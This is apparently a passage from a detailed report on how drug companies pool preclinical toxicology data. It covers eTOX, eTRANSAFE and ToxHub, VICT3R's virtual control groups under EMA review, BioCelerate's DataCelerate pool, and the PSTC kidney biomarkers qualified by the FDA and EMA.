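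That is a good reason to hide the structures, but a weaker one for withholding the rest. The analysis of blood markers didn't need structures, so outsiders could have repeated and improved it if the consortium had released those results without compound or company names. Instead it published only the small sample. The companies might answer that a competitor could still recognise some compounds from an unusual pattern of toxicity. A large free release would also have made the database harder to sell, and the partners were relying on sales to maintain it.

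Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues (2021) report in *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* that the successor project, eTRANSAFE, had added 6,500 eTOX studies to its own platform, about 1,700 fewer than eTOX held when it ended. IHI recommended in 2026 that others build on eTOX's data-sharing arrangements, but this does not show that anyone still sells the original database or adds to it.

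## eTRANSAFE and VICT3R: from old reports to animal-level data

The eTOX database described groups of animals. A user could see that four of ten rats on the highest dose had damaged livers and that the group's average level of the liver enzyme ALT had risen, but not whether it had risen in the same four rats. Its successor, eTRANSAFE, collected records of individual animals, which can show this. The project ran from September 2017 to February 2023, again with IMI funding and thirteen companies, including the chemical maker BASF. It mainly aimed to find out when harm in animals predicts side effects in people.

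### What the new records contained

An American rule made the change practical. Since December 2016, the FDA has required companies to submit animal studies for new drugs in an electronic format, the Standard for Exchange of Nonclinical Data (SEND), which can hold each animal's results separately. Companies therefore had to produce files that a shared database could read, whether or not they meant to share them. Sanz, Pognan and colleagues report in *eTRANSAFE*, their 2023 account of the project, that the companies exported the data directly from their laboratory computer systems. This avoided the errors people make when copying figures from reports by hand.

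SEND records what happened to each animal, but not the study scientists' judgement of whether the compound caused it. eTOX had used these judgements to compare blood markers with liver damage. According to Pognan and colleagues, the project therefore designed an extra section for these conclusions, and software to find them in written reports. Thirteen toxicology experts marked up findings in 181 reports, more than 3,000 sentences in all, to train and test the software. Specialists would still have to check whatever it found.

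The project took data on side effects in people from public sources such as ClinicalTrials.gov and FAERS, the FDA's collection of reports of suspected side effects. The companies added data from the periodic safety reports they send to regulators about drugs on the market. By early 2021 they had also contributed laboratory test results for 539 compounds, showing which unintended targets each one acts on.

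Animal pathologists and doctors describe harm in different words, so the partners matched the terms in SEND and MedDRA, the standard dictionary of human side effects, to a third medical vocabulary that covers both. They built these matches into a search platform called ToxHub, which eventually covered twelve databases. A toxicologist could look up a drug, or molecules similar to it, and compare what happened in animals with what happened in patients.

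Some gaps between the animal and human records would remain even with better vocabulary. After an animal study, pathologists examine almost every organ under a microscope, but doctors rarely take tissue from people in a trial. A liver change seen in rats may be missing from the human data because nobody looked for it.

### Donated but not shared

At the project's midpoint, the companies were donating studies faster than they had in eTOX. But Pognan and colleagues reported in 2021 that the companies had classified 91% of the donated data as not shareable within the consortium. Lhasa, again the honest broker for the animal data, held this material, and the other companies could not read it.

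The 91% doesn't show that companies had become more secretive since eTOX, where users could see the structures of three-quarters of the compounds. The eTOX figure left out studies that companies kept private, whereas in eTRANSAFE companies also deposited studies that they had not cleared for release. Some of those studies may have been waiting for a decision. The 91% does mean that the number of donated studies is a very poor guide to how much the members could use.

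Pognan and colleagues call legal barriers to full sharing the most significant remaining problem. The mid-term review led to an extra progress report, listed on CORDIS, about what the partners were doing to secure enough good data.

### What partial sharing removes

To remedy this, the partners made more use of partial sharing, which eTOX had offered through its confidential class. eTRANSAFE surveyed its companies to agree on a standard list of what to remove. *Guidelines for FAIR sharing of preclinical safety and off-target pharmacology data* (Briggs, Bosc and colleagues, 2021) describes the list as a consensus. Lhasa Limited (2022) translated it into SEND fields for a conference poster.

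| What the fields could reveal | Examples of fields to remove |
|---|---|
| The compound | Name, structure, registry number, batch number, study title, labels of dose groups |
| How it works | Drug class, intended target, mode of action |
| The owner | Sponsoring company |
| The people involved | Study director, evaluators, free-text comments |
| Other private information | Study number, animal licence number, the liquid or other carrier for the dose |

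Dose group labels are on the agreed list of excluded fields, probably because companies often write the compound's internal code in them. Deleting only the structure and the drug's name would therefore not be enough to hide the compound. The list also includes the disease the drug was meant to treat and the drug's results in tests for unintended targets.

The animals' measurements and the pathologists' findings remain, and Pognan and colleagues see four uses for them. One is to collect results from untreated control animals, which researchers can use to work out what is normal. Another is to study how often a kind of damage occurs and which species is most sensitive to it, since neither question requires a chemical structure.

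The third use is as a lead. A toxicologist who sees a rare finding in a new compound may discover that another company's anonymous compound also caused it, and can then ask the owner for more information under a confidential agreement between the two companies. The shared record does not name the owner, so the broker would presumably have to pass on the request. This could be valuable, but Pognan and colleagues also report that some companies consider particular toxic effects sensitive in themselves, especially rare ones or ones that point to how the drug works. Owners might therefore hide the findings for which such requests would be most useful.

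The fourth use is a future one. A study becomes less sensitive as its owner loses interest in the compound, so Pognan and colleagues recommend depositing it early and changing its status later. If it is collected only when the owner is ready to share it, the staff who understood it may have left. But data deposited early may also become less useful before they are shared. Sarntivijai, Blomberg and colleagues (2022), in *eTRANSAFE*, a paper on the project's data policies, warn that data rapidly lose value if nobody updates them.

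The companies largely agreed on how to make these decisions. An owner first checks whether the data are already public, then whether they still matter to its strategy, and then whether sharing them would cause a legal or patent conflict. Finally, it can reclassify the data so that it can share them later. Lhasa reports that some companies turned these steps into standard procedures and could then respond to requests more effectively. Sarntivijai and colleagues recommend agreeing on criteria with senior managers in advance, so that each case doesn't need separate approval. That would have saved the eTOX companies a lot of time. But owners don't have to reclassify their data, and a fixed date for reviewing each study would give the early-deposit plan a better chance of working.

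Partial sharing also conflicts with eTRANSAFE's main aim, which is to compare drugs' effects in animals and people. If a company withholds a drug's name and structure, nobody else can connect the drug's animal studies to the human data. This isn't a problem for compounds that never reached human trials, since they have no human data to connect.

By the end, the companies had contributed almost 10,000 repeat-dose studies that were not available anywhere else. Sanz and colleagues list the eTOX database separately, so this total probably excludes its studies. They write that the companies "shared" the new studies, but don't say how many other members could read in full, in part or not at all. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 5*, the project's last progress summary, doesn't give this breakdown either. If the proportion that members could read in full had stayed the same since the midpoint,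 it would have amounted to only about 900 studies. The true number may have been higher, because the partners had spent two more years trying to release data.

### Skin damage from cancer drugs

Sanz and colleagues describe a worked example in which the project used ToxHub to study drugs whose identities were known. The drugs were kinase inhibitors, which treat cancer by blocking enzymes that help cells grow and divide. They often damage the skin badly enough to limit the dose, and the aim was to find out which animal species best predicts this damage in patients.

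They first searched the animal data for skin findings and found four kinase inhibitors with results from more than one species: gefitinib, imatinib, nilotinib and vandetanib. They then looked for severe skin reactions to the same drugs in the clinical trial data and FAERS. Nilotinib had only a few entries in the trial data and none in FAERS. The other three had various entries for severe problems such as ulcers and dermatitis.

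Rats were the most sensitive species. They developed skin thinning and ulcers, which also occurred in patients taking gefitinib and imatinib, while monkeys were clearly less sensitive. This finding is useful because toxicologists might otherwise expect monkeys to be the better guide to human skin. Sanz and colleagues note that it agrees with an earlier analysis of a wider range of drugs.

The evidence from these four drugs is weak. FAERS counts reports, which depend partly on how many people take a drug and how readily their doctors suspect it. A species whose skin reacts to every drug would also be sensitive, but it could not show which drugs are safer for people. Nilotinib produced few severe reactions in people, so if rats given nilotinib had healthy skin, the rat results would have distinguished the safer drug from the others. Sanz and colleagues do not report the skin findings for those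 rats.

### What happened to ToxHub

Unlike eTOX, eTRANSAFE planned from the start for what would happen after its grant ended, and its objectives included a business plan. Shortly after the funding ended, it handed its platform, ToxHub, to Instem, a British company that sells software to drug developers. Instem's *Transfer of ToxHub Platform and launch of Centrus®* (2023) sets out the terms. Instem received exclusive rights to take over the platform with no initial capital payment, after the consortium had spent about €41 million building it. It also gained ownership of core parts of the software and a permanent right to use data from many of the studies. In return, Instem planned to spend about £2.5 million on start-up costs in the first year and sell subscriptions to the platform under the name Centrus.

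Only some of the studies moved with the software. Bayer was the first subscriber and brought in about 1,000 of its own studies. Instem said it would add the other companies' data as they subscribed. The pool therefore restarted at about a tenth of its former size, and each company had to decide again whether to join. Adding companies' data only when they subscribe discourages free-riding, but it gives the first subscribers little of their competitors' data. Bayer's head of investigational toxicology praised Centrus for allowing comparisons with other companies' unpublished data, but at that point those comparisons depended mostly on the other companies signing up.

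Instem also called itself the new honest broker. Sarntivijai and colleagues had argued the year before that companies more easily trust a not-for-profit broker with no conflict of interest. Instem was a listed company that expected to earn revenue from the data. But it already supplied software to all thirteen members and did not develop drugs, so it had a strong reason to protect their secrets.

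Instem still offers Centrus and advertises access to data from drug companies. Its launch announcement named only Bayer as a subscriber, so it is hard to judge how much of the original pool its customers can now search. Separately, eTRANSAFE left copies of project data and software with Pompeu Fabra University (UPF) in Barcelona, where members can use them for research. The partners also published most of their software tools as open source.

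### Records of animals that never received the drug

The project's work with control animals grew the most afterwards. A typical toxicity study has one control group for every three groups given the drug. Control animals go through the same handling and dosing procedure, but receive the carrier without the drug.

Competitors can learn almost nothing about a drug from control animals, which never received it. Pognan and colleagues report a common understanding among the companies that they could share data from these animals without restriction, because nobody could trace the data back to a compound or the way it works. BioCelerate, a pool that the companies run themselves, also has a module for control data.

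A company with records of enough past control animals might use them in place of some or all of the live controls in a new study. Toxicologists call this a virtual control group. eTRANSAFE began by collecting control data from four-week rat studies at five companies. The partners planned to measure how much the results varied within each company before comparing companies.

### Choosing past animals for a new study

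Suppose a company wants to run a two-week study in young male rats without live controls. It needs data from past control rats that resemble the ones it will dose. Averaging every control rat in the database wouldn't work, because an older rat from another breeder, dosed by injection, would be a poor comparison.

EMA's *Draft Qualification opinion for Virtual Control Groups (VCG)*, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published in 2026, lists the matching criteria that companies used in a test of the method:

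- the laboratory, the housing conditions and the supplier of the animals
- species, strain and sex
- how and how often staff gave the dose, for how long, with what carrier, and whether the animals had a recovery period
- when the earlier study took place
- the animal's age and starting weight

The companies matched animals by starting weight in every reanalysis. They then compared the new results with the original ones, including which organs the drug appeared to harm and what the blood tests and other measurements showed.

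This list conflicts with eTRANSAFE's rules for partial sharing, which remove the carrier from the record. Scientists need to know the carrier because it can itself affect the animals, but a company may consider the carrier's recipe private. The laboratory's name can cause a similar problem because it may identify the owner. Control data are much less sensitive than the rest of a study, but companies can't always both anonymize them and keep everything needed for matching.

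### How the comparison can go wrong

Live control animals are in the same building at the same time as the treated animals. If the laboratory replaces the machine that measures liver enzymes, the readings change equally in both groups and the difference between them stays the same. If the controls came from past studies, the new machine would change only the treated animals' readings, and so would change the difference.

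In an invented example, past control rats averaged 40 units of ALT, but healthy rats measured on a new machine average 50. A harmless drug leaves treated rats at 50, which is normal compared with live controls but looks like a 25% rise compared with the past ones. The error can also go the other way. If past controls averaged 50 and healthy rats now average 40, a drug that raises ALT by 10 would look harmless. In both cases, the effect measured against past controls is the drug's real effect plus the change in the baseline since the earlier studies.

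A larger database doesn't solve this, because adding past animals makes the historical average more precise but doesn't correct for a baseline that has since moved. Using only recent studies reduces the drift but leaves fewer animals to choose from. Live controls also reveal accidents during the study, such as an infection in the animal house, which past records can't show.

Differences between laboratories cause the same problem. Pognan and colleagues ask whether researchers can combine data from rats of the same strain and breeder if the rats were studied at different sites. Microscope findings are a particular problem because they depend on a pathologist's opinion, and one pathologist may record a slight change that another ignores.

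Missing measurements are another problem. In Technology Networks' *Virtual Control Groups Could Reduce Animal Testing in Drug Development*, Laura Lotfi of the contract laboratory Charles River says AI can fill gaps in past records using data from other animals. This may be reasonable for a routine blood value. But estimated values tend to be closer to the average than real ones, so a control group with many of them could vary less than a real one. Ordinary variation in the treated group might then look like a drug effect.

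A laboratory can limit these risks by replacing only some of its control animals. The remaining live controls would show whether the baseline had moved, although a very small group might reveal only a large change.

### VICT3R and its shared database

In September 2024, many of the same people started VICT3R, a three-and-a-half-year project to develop virtual control groups and persuade regulators to accept them. PRBB's *Reducing the use of animals in toxicological research with data science* describes a consortium of 33 institutions, including 19 drug companies, with a budget of €28 million, about half of it public. By October 2025, the project had 37 partners in 12 countries and a budget of about €30 million. Its 23 industry partners included makers of veterinary medicines and crop chemicals as well as drug companies. IHI lists €13.5 million in EU funding, all of it for universities, research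 institutes, small firms and similar organisations.

The project's database grew quickly, reaching more than 100,000 control-animal records in SEND format by August 2025, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. UPF is the honest broker, and partners get access under data-sharing agreements. Like Lhasa in eTOX, UPF has a stake in the project but doesn't compete with the contributors. It also coordinates the project and receives the largest share of the EU money.

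If matching requires animals from the same laboratory, a company that tests drugs in its own laboratory has little direct use for a competitor's records, because its best matches are in its own archive. It can still use the pool to learn which differences between studies matter and how often a rare abnormality appears in untreated animals. Pooling should help more when companies send studies to contract laboratories. One such laboratory may have treated control animals the same way for dozens of clients, each of which holds only its own results. Three contract laboratories, Charles River, Labcorp and Scantox, have agreed to contribute data to VICT3R, and their data may be more useful than data from a few more drug companies.

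There is a good case for opening these records to outsiders. The main reason for secrecy in eTOX hardly applies to untreated animals. Independent statisticians could test the matching methods, a useful check because the companies developing those methods expect to save money by using them. Small drug firms could use the records without joining a large consortium.

As with eTOX, the companies could reply that somebody has to pay for the database. They could also point out that free access would reduce the incentive to join, and that dates, sites and carriers might reveal how much work a company is doing and where. These are reasons to delay publication or remove some fields, though each removed field makes matching harder. They are weak reasons to keep all the records within the consortium, especially since public money has paid for nearly half the project.

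### What regulators have accepted

VICT3R asked EMA to assess virtual controls for dose-range-finding studies, the early studies that help toxicologists choose doses for the main ones. Pognan and colleagues noted in 2021 that companies could already use virtual controls in these studies without formal approval, because the studies do not have to meet the strict quality rules of Good Laboratory Practice. EMA's approval would still make it safer for a company to rely on the results when justifying its choice of doses to a regulator.

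For the application, four companies reanalysed 28 past studies in five species, an average of fewer than six per species, according to slides by VICT3R on the FDA's website. These studies had real controls, so the companies could directly compare the results with real and virtual controls. VICT3R plans to make the same comparison in new studies, according to UPF. That would be a harder test because nobody would know the live controls' results when choosing the virtual ones.

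In the *Initial Qualification Procedure List of Issues and Replies*, EMA's experts asked about important measurements missing from the database. The international test guidelines that VICT3R had cited do not require everything that EMA recommends measuring in a repeat-dose study. A virtual control group cannot provide a comparison for something that nobody measured in the past animals.

On 31 March 2026, EMA opened a consultation on a draft opinion in favour of the method. Its human medicines committee accepted that virtual controls can replace live ones, but only in rat dose-range-finding studies outside Good Laboratory Practice. Europa Press's *La EMA inicia consulta pública para reducir el uso de ratas* reports that EMA also requires that virtual controls not compromise a study's results or endanger people in later trials. Moran (2026), in *EMA poised to approve first NAM to replace live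 animal controls*, says the draft is limited in scope but is the agency's first formal endorsement of a new method of this kind for data that could end up in a marketing application.

The limits make sense. If a virtual control group hides a toxic effect in a dose-range-finding study, the company will probably choose doses that are too high for the main study. More animals may suffer, but comparison with the main study's live controls should reveal the mistake before anyone gives the drug to people. A false alarm could lead the company to choose doses too low to reveal the drug's real dangers, and it might have to repeat the main study. Without live controls in the main study, a hidden effect could go unnoticed until the first human trial.

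VICT3R's figure of up to 25% fewer animals is the most that a study with four equal groups can save, and it requires replacing every control animal with a virtual one. The draft would allow this only in one species and one kind of preliminary study, so the reduction across all of a company's animal testing would be much smaller.

The consultation closed in mid-May 2026. *Planned STP Response to EMA Draft Qualification Opinion on VCGs* (Brewer, 2026) announced that the Society of Toxicologic Pathology was preparing a response. The Society's members make many of the judgements that virtual controls would have to reproduce. EMA does not appear to have issued a final opinion by early October. VICT3R was preparing a similar application to the FDA. It had also begun talks about a guidance document with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which publishes international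 guidelines for safety tests.

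## BioCelerate: a pool run by the companies themselves

In early 2016, during eTOX's last year, six drug companies started their own pool without public money: Boehringer Ingelheim, Bristol-Myers Squibb (BMS), Eli Lilly, GlaxoSmithKline, Novo Nordisk and Shionogi. They set it up as BioCelerate, a subsidiary of TransCelerate, a not-for-profit organisation that large drug companies had founded in 2012 to make clinical trials more efficient.

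Their main question was narrower than eTOX's. When a compound harmed animals, the companies wanted to know whether the harm came from the drug's intended action (on-target) or from something else the molecule does (off-target). Chemists may be able to redesign a molecule to avoid off-target harm. A single company rarely has enough compounds aimed at one target to tell the two apart, but several companies together might.

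### Who pays and who can join

The member companies fund BioCelerate, which keeps its finances separate from those of its parent, TransCelerate. BioCentury's *Transcending TransCelerate* reported at the launch that BioCelerate had not disclosed its membership fees. Only TransCelerate members can join, which excludes universities and contract laboratories. TransCelerate had 19 members at the launch.

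According to Pink Sheet's *TransCelerate Carves Out New Group For Preclinical Collaboration* (2016), some members had considered founding a separate organisation, but they chose a subsidiary because it could reuse TransCelerate's policies, infrastructure and governance. The six contributing companies ran the pool themselves through representatives on the subsidiary's governing board.

BioCelerate grew slowly. *DataCelerate Harmonizes Data, Unifies Companies During Drug Development* (Ross, 2018) reported that five companies were using the toxicology pool in August 2018. Pfizer and Janssen joined BioCelerate in 2019, but it had only seven members by March 2021. Since it had six founders, at least one company must have left.

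### What members have to share

BioCelerate does not appear to have published its data-sharing agreement. Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from interviews with Mike Graziano, the BMS toxicologist who led the project.

In April 2016 the companies were still negotiating how early in a drug's development to start sharing data. Graziano told Alsumidaie (2016), in *Pharma Sharing Tox Data*, that they saw no problem with sharing data on drugs already on the market. He hoped they would eventually share much earlier, once the owner had filed patents and made the compound public. He acknowledged that the pool might increase competition between companies working on the same target. That fits Krieger's finding that firms are most likely to drop a project when a rival's drug for the same disease, using the same technology, fails.

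By September 2018, the companies had settled on a low required minimum of one compound, or one set of studies on a compound, per member per year, according to *New Data Sharing Platform—DataCelerate—Aims to Improve Clinical Development* (Alsumidaie, 2018). Members could not publish any of the pooled data or give them to health authorities.

Companies therefore had to contribute to get access, but only a little. The minimum is a number of compounds, so if members can choose which compound to share, as seems likely, a company can meet it with one that its rivals have little interest in. If seven companies each gave the minimum, they would add seven compounds a year and need about 280 years to match the 1,947 in eTOX.

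An advantage of the low minimum is that a company's lawyers need to clear only one compound a year. In eTOX, companies had to clear thousands of old reports, which held up the project for years.

If a rival's studies show that a toxic effect comes from the target, a company can use that finding to decide whether to continue, but the ban on giving data to health authorities prevents it from submitting those studies to the FDA to support its case. The ban probably keeps little from the FDA, which would often already have the studies if their owner had applied to test the drug in people in the United States.

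### What rivals can see

DataCelerate, the platform that holds the data, went live in mid-2018 and runs on technology from Accenture, a consulting company. Members can upload SEND files for newer studies and PDFs for older ones, with identifying details removed. They can also download the data into their own systems, which carries the same risk for the data's owners as eTOX's local copies.

At first the agreement did not cover chemical structures. Graziano told Ross that members were changing it to let owners include structures voluntarily, and in 2019 BioCelerate announced that members would be able to search by structure later that year. TransCelerate lists predicting toxicity from structure among the platform's possible uses, but this can work only for compounds whose owners have shared the structure. Nothing public suggests that BioCelerate has a neutral organisation like Lhasa to hold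 the structures that owners don't share.

BioCelerate lets members search by pharmacologic class, which describes how a drug works, whereas eTRANSAFE's list for partial sharing removes both the class and the target. The class is sensitive because competitors can learn from it that one of a handful of companies has taken a drug of that kind as far as animal studies. But without it, members couldn't find the studies they need to separate on-target from off-target harm.

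Several other terms are not public, including the full list of what companies remove from a file, who can see the file before then, and what a departing member can ask the others to delete.

BioCelerate's announcements do not give the total number of studies either. In 2019 it reported that nearly 80% of the studies were in SEND format and that it had identified eight targets in the database, two of which had more than one compound. The pool must therefore have held at least ten compounds, and possibly many more with unidentified targets. For the six targets with only one compound, a member could make a comparison only if it had a compound of its own for that target.

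### Is it the target or the molecule?

Shionogi used the pool to study an enzyme that is a drug target, according to TransCelerate's *How Shionogi and Bristol Myers Squibb Leverage Data Sharing* (2021). Shionogi's toxicologists searched by pharmacologic class and found two studies, each of a different compound. Their own data brought the total to four. All four studies showed damage to the adrenal glands, which make hormones. Because different molecules had affected the same organ, Shionogi suspected that blocking the enzyme was the cause.

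Suppose, for illustration, that one compound in five affects the adrenals for reasons unrelated to its target, and that a company has seen adrenal effects in its own compound. The chance that one rival compound also has them by coincidence is 20%, and the chance that two unrelated ones both do is 4%. A second comparison compound therefore strengthens the evidence considerably, but in 2019 only two of the pool's targets had more than one compound of any kind.

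The 4% assumes the molecules are unrelated. Companies working on the same target often make similar molecules, which could share an off-target effect, and nobody can rule this out without the structures. Adrenal changes are also a common response to stress in animals on high doses. Shionogi's conclusion is reasonable, but confirming it would require either the structures or a compound from a clearly different chemical family. TransCelerate's account does not mention any decision Shionogi made as a result.

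BMS toxicologists made a similar comparison between their company's compound and another company's, looking at doses, the amount of drug in the animals' bodies and the organs affected across six studies. The main organs affected were similar in both species, which again suggested an on-target effect. The microscope findings overlapped only partly, and the team thought the findings might show different stages of the same kind of damage.

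In the account, a BMS toxicologist also writes that the comparison made the team more confident that patients would tolerate the drug. This does not follow from the rest of the account, because an effect that comes from the target is harder to remove by redesigning the drug and could be just as harmful in people. The comparison would be reassuring if the other company had already given its drug to patients safely, but the account does not mention that.

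### Four studies that anyone can download

Carfagna, Ahmed and colleagues built software to speed up these comparisons (*Cross study analyses of SEND data*, 2024). They tried it on four studies from the pool, a one-month rat study and a one-month dog study for each of two compounds intended for the same target.

The software first groups measurements by organ or organ system. The group for the blood-forming system, for example, includes microscope findings in the bone marrow, thymus and spleen. It then scores each result by comparing the dosed animals with control animals from the same study, and plots the scores so a toxicologist can see which organs each compound affected. The results pointed to possible on-target effects on the liver, the kidneys and the blood-forming system.

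Using each study's own controls corrects for many differences between laboratories, but not for differences in dose, which also made the eTOX studies hard to compare. Users can change how much weight each measurement gets, so two toxicologists could draw different conclusions from the same studies.

The companies allowed the release of all four sets of records, including data on individual animals, with identifying information removed. Anyone can download them as *Data for: Cross study analyses of SEND data* (2025), so outsiders can repeat this analysis, but not the Shionogi or BMS comparisons. The ban on publishing pooled data therefore has exceptions, presumably when the owners agree. But the owners chose which compounds to release, so the release doesn't show that they could safely share the rest.

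### Making SEND files comparable

Carfagna and colleagues' analysis came out of a partnership between BioCelerate and the FDA, which *FDA and BioCelerate Join Forces on Nonclinical Research* (Mulero, 2019) reported in June 2019. The partners wanted to fix a weakness in SEND. Todd Page of Eli Lilly told Applied Clinical Trials that SEND's designers had meant it for looking at one study at a time and had left companies some freedom in how to fill it in. One laboratory might enter an animal's age in days and another in weeks. A person reading a single study can cope with this, but software that searches hundreds of studies will miscount.

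In one test, the partners used software to match different terms for "increased cellularity" (more cells than normal in a tissue) in the records of 873 control animals.

| Tissue | Animals with the finding before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 6 (0.7%) | 56 (6.4%) |
| Spleen | 21 (2.4%) | 24 (2.7%) |

Many of the lung cases had been recorded under other names, such as an increase in one type of immune cell. Before the matching, the finding seemed much rarer in the lung than in the spleen, but afterwards it was more than twice as common in the lung. A company working from the original files could easily have blamed its drug for a lung change that is fairly common in untreated animals.

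By June 2021 the partners had published two joint papers and, according to BioCelerate, sent their proposals to the organisation that maintains SEND. They also released software free of charge. This work made their methods public, but the pool itself stayed closed.

### Why the FDA can't open its own archive

The FDA has a much larger collection than any of these pools could easily build. It had received close to 1,000 studies in SEND format by about 2019 and more than 10,000 by 2024. TransCelerate acknowledges in its description of the *Toxicology & Background Control Data Sharing Initiative* that regulators tend to have a better view of the data than companies do. Letting every company search the FDA's archive would seem simpler.

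The law prevents the FDA from sharing the toxicity files that companies submit in confidence, often with an application to begin human trials. Federal officials can be prosecuted for disclosing trade secrets they learn through their work, and the FDA generally can't even confirm that such an application exists until the company has made it public.

There is also a good reason for the law. A company in a voluntary pool can keep its most sensitive compounds out, but it must give the FDA the required studies to test its drug in people. If the agency shared these studies, competitors would learn about every project at about the time it reached human trials. Companies might then run fewer optional studies or wait for others to go first, as Cunningham and colleagues found some companies doing with phase II trials.

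The FDA can still publish statistics from the archive. Suppose one of ten male rats on the highest dose of a drug has dead liver tissue, and no rat in the other groups does. FDA scientists found dead liver tissue in about 2% of untreated male rats of the age typical at the end of a one-month study, and in about 8% of those old enough to have finished a six-month study. Even if the drug has no effect, the chance that at least one rat in a group of ten is affected is 18% at the 2% rate and 57% at the 8% rate. One affected rat is therefore only weak evidence that the drug caused the damage in a one-month study, and almost no evidence of it in a six-month study.

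These rates help every company and reveal nothing about anyone's drug. The same approach would be riskier for drug effects, because if only two companies had submitted compounds for a target, either could subtract its own results from the published total and work out the other's.

### The pool in 2025 and 2026

In August 2026, TransCelerate's page *What Is DataCelerate®?* still listed the toxicology module, which is open only to members, and TransCelerate does not appear to have announced the end of the pool. The page describes uploading as voluntary. This may mean that the yearly minimum no longer applies, or only that companies are free not to join.

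Members appear not to have used it much. In 2021, three years after the launch, BioCelerate said it was working on a strategy to increase both the amount of data and the use of the platform. It has since put effort into work that doesn't depend on the pool. In 2023, according to TransCelerate's *BioCelerate Uniting the Preclinical Ecosystem*, it started a forum that also included regulators, contract laboratories and software companies, and held a public webinar on virtual control groups. In May 2026, the latest dated news on BioCelerate's home page was the appointment of a chief executive who had taken over in January 2023.

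TransCelerate's annual report for 2025, *The Power of Forward*, says that use of DataCelerate more than doubled that year. It attributes the increase to the sharing of clinical data, which the platform also holds, so the figure is not evidence that toxicologists were using the animal studies more. The report also describes a newer project with the FDA to match terms for harm in animals with terms for harm in people, which eTRANSAFE had already tried to do for ToxHub.

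## Pools built around a regulator's demand: biomarkers and impurities

BioCelerate's members share studies without knowing whether anyone will find a use for them. Companies have a clearer reason to share when they all need a regulator to accept the same evidence. Drug companies have pooled tests for organ damage because they wanted regulators to trust the results. They have also pooled data on impurities, which regulators require them to assess.

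### Why one company's test was not enough

If a drug has damaged rats' kidneys at high doses, its developer may still want to try lower doses in people. Doctors need to notice any kidney damage early enough to stop the drug. The standard tests measure creatinine and urea in the blood, two waste products that healthy kidneys remove. According to *Specific effects on kidneys relevant for performing a dietary cumulative risk assessment*, a paper on pesticide residues, creatinine can stay fairly normal until about half of the kidney's filtering units are lost. It can also rise in an animal that is only dehydrated.

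Drug companies had developed better tests, mostly for proteins that appear in urine when kidney cells are injured. Measurable signs of damage like these are called biomarkers. But each company used its own methods, and the FDA could make little use of the results because no one independent had checked them.

A single company could not easily solve this. Regulators need data on many compounds before they accept a biomarker, and producing that data costs more than one company can easily afford, according to *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, a journal article on the group that eventually did the work. Different companies also owned the intellectual property on different markers.

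In March 2006 the Critical Path Institute (C-Path) and a group of drug companies formed the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium (PSTC). C-Path is a non-profit in Tucson, Arizona, whose founding partners in 2005 were the FDA, the University of Arizona and the research institute SRI International. The announcement, reproduced by Drug Discovery Online as *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006), gives the number of companies as five but names eight. Membership later grew to sixteen.

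### How the members checked each other's tests

Each company described its methods to the others, and another member then tested whether it could reproduce the results. C-Path collected and summarised the results for the FDA, which advised the consortium but did not join it. A separate working group dealt with each organ.

To check a kidney marker, toxicologists give rats a substance that may harm the kidney, measure the marker in the rats' urine and compare it with the damage a pathologist sees under the microscope. A good marker rises when the tissue is damaged and stays flat when it isn't.

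This comparison doesn't require knowing what the substance was. PSTC's pancreas group tested four new markers using known poisons and some of its members' own drug candidates, which C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* lists only as "proprietary". A company could therefore contribute evidence from a compound without revealing its structure. Hiding a structure made a study useless for read-across in eTOX, but here the other members lost almost nothing by it.

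### From 23 candidates to seven accepted markers

The kidney group began with 23 candidate markers. Seven of them had data good enough to submit, according to *Why Medical Product Development Has Special Requirements* (Woosley, 2010), a set of slides from Woosley's time as C-Path's president. The seven are albumin, β2-microglobulin, clusterin, cystatin C, trefoil factor-3, total protein in the urine, and kidney injury molecule-1 (KIM-1).

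The kidney markers reflect damage in different places. *Aminoglycoside-induced nephrotoxicity in children*, a review of kidney damage from one class of antibiotics, explains that only KIM-1 is specific to the proximal tubule, the first stretch of tubing after the kidney's filter. Total protein reflects damage to the filter itself, and trefoil factor-3 comes from the ducts at the far end. A toxicologist who measures several markers can therefore get some idea of where the injury is.

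| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2006 | C-Path and the companies announce PSTC |
| 15 June 2007 | PSTC submits data on seven markers to the FDA and EMA together |
| 7 April 2008 | Both agencies accept the seven markers for use in drug development |
| 2018 | The FDA accepts a combined measure of six markers for some early human trials |
| September 2022 | PSTC and a partner submit a plan for wider use in people |
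| December 2024 | The FDA accepts the plan |
| By September 2025 | C-Path and its partner submit the full evidence |

The first acceptance came about two years after the consortium's launch, which was quick considering that the agencies had to create a review process for it. Such an acceptance, which regulators call a qualification, lets companies use a marker for a stated purpose without proving each time that it works. Japan's regulator later qualified the same seven markers.

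The 2008 decision covered animal studies, and the evidence came from rats. A company could show more convincingly whether a dose had harmed a rat's kidneys, but it couldn't rely on the markers to protect volunteers in a trial. Extending their use to human trials took another ten years and a partnership with the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, an American charity that supports medical research. Only three of the original seven markers (KIM-1, cystatin C and clusterin) are among the six in the human test.

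The 2018 qualification is also narrow. It applies only to phase I trials in healthy volunteers when there is already reason to suspect kidney damage. Doctors can use the combined measure to judge whether a dose is harming the kidneys of the group taking it, but not to decide whether one volunteer should stop taking the drug. They must still run the old tests as well.

C-Path and its partner hope to widen this use. The FDA took more than two years to accept their plan, longer than PSTC took to go from its launch to its first qualification. C-Path's *BmDR Newsletter September 2025* (2025) reported that the two had submitted the full package of evidence.

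PSTC has also had some success beyond the kidney. The FDA has qualified glutamate dehydrogenase (GLDH), an enzyme found mainly in the liver, for use in trials alongside the enzyme ALT. Muscles also contain ALT, so a patient with muscular dystrophy can have high ALT and a healthy liver. GLDH helps doctors tell whether high ALT comes from the liver or from muscle. For damage to muscles, blood vessels and the pancreas, PSTC has so far obtained letters of support, in which a regulator encourages companies to keep studying a marker but does not qualify it.

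### Did companies use the new tests?

According to C-Path, members shared more than 90 animal studies and more than ten clinical studies to support these applications. That is about 1% as many studies as eTOX contains. But the consortium had chosen its questions in advance, and regulators answered several of them. Neither of the main accounts of eTOX mentions a decision about a drug that the database changed.

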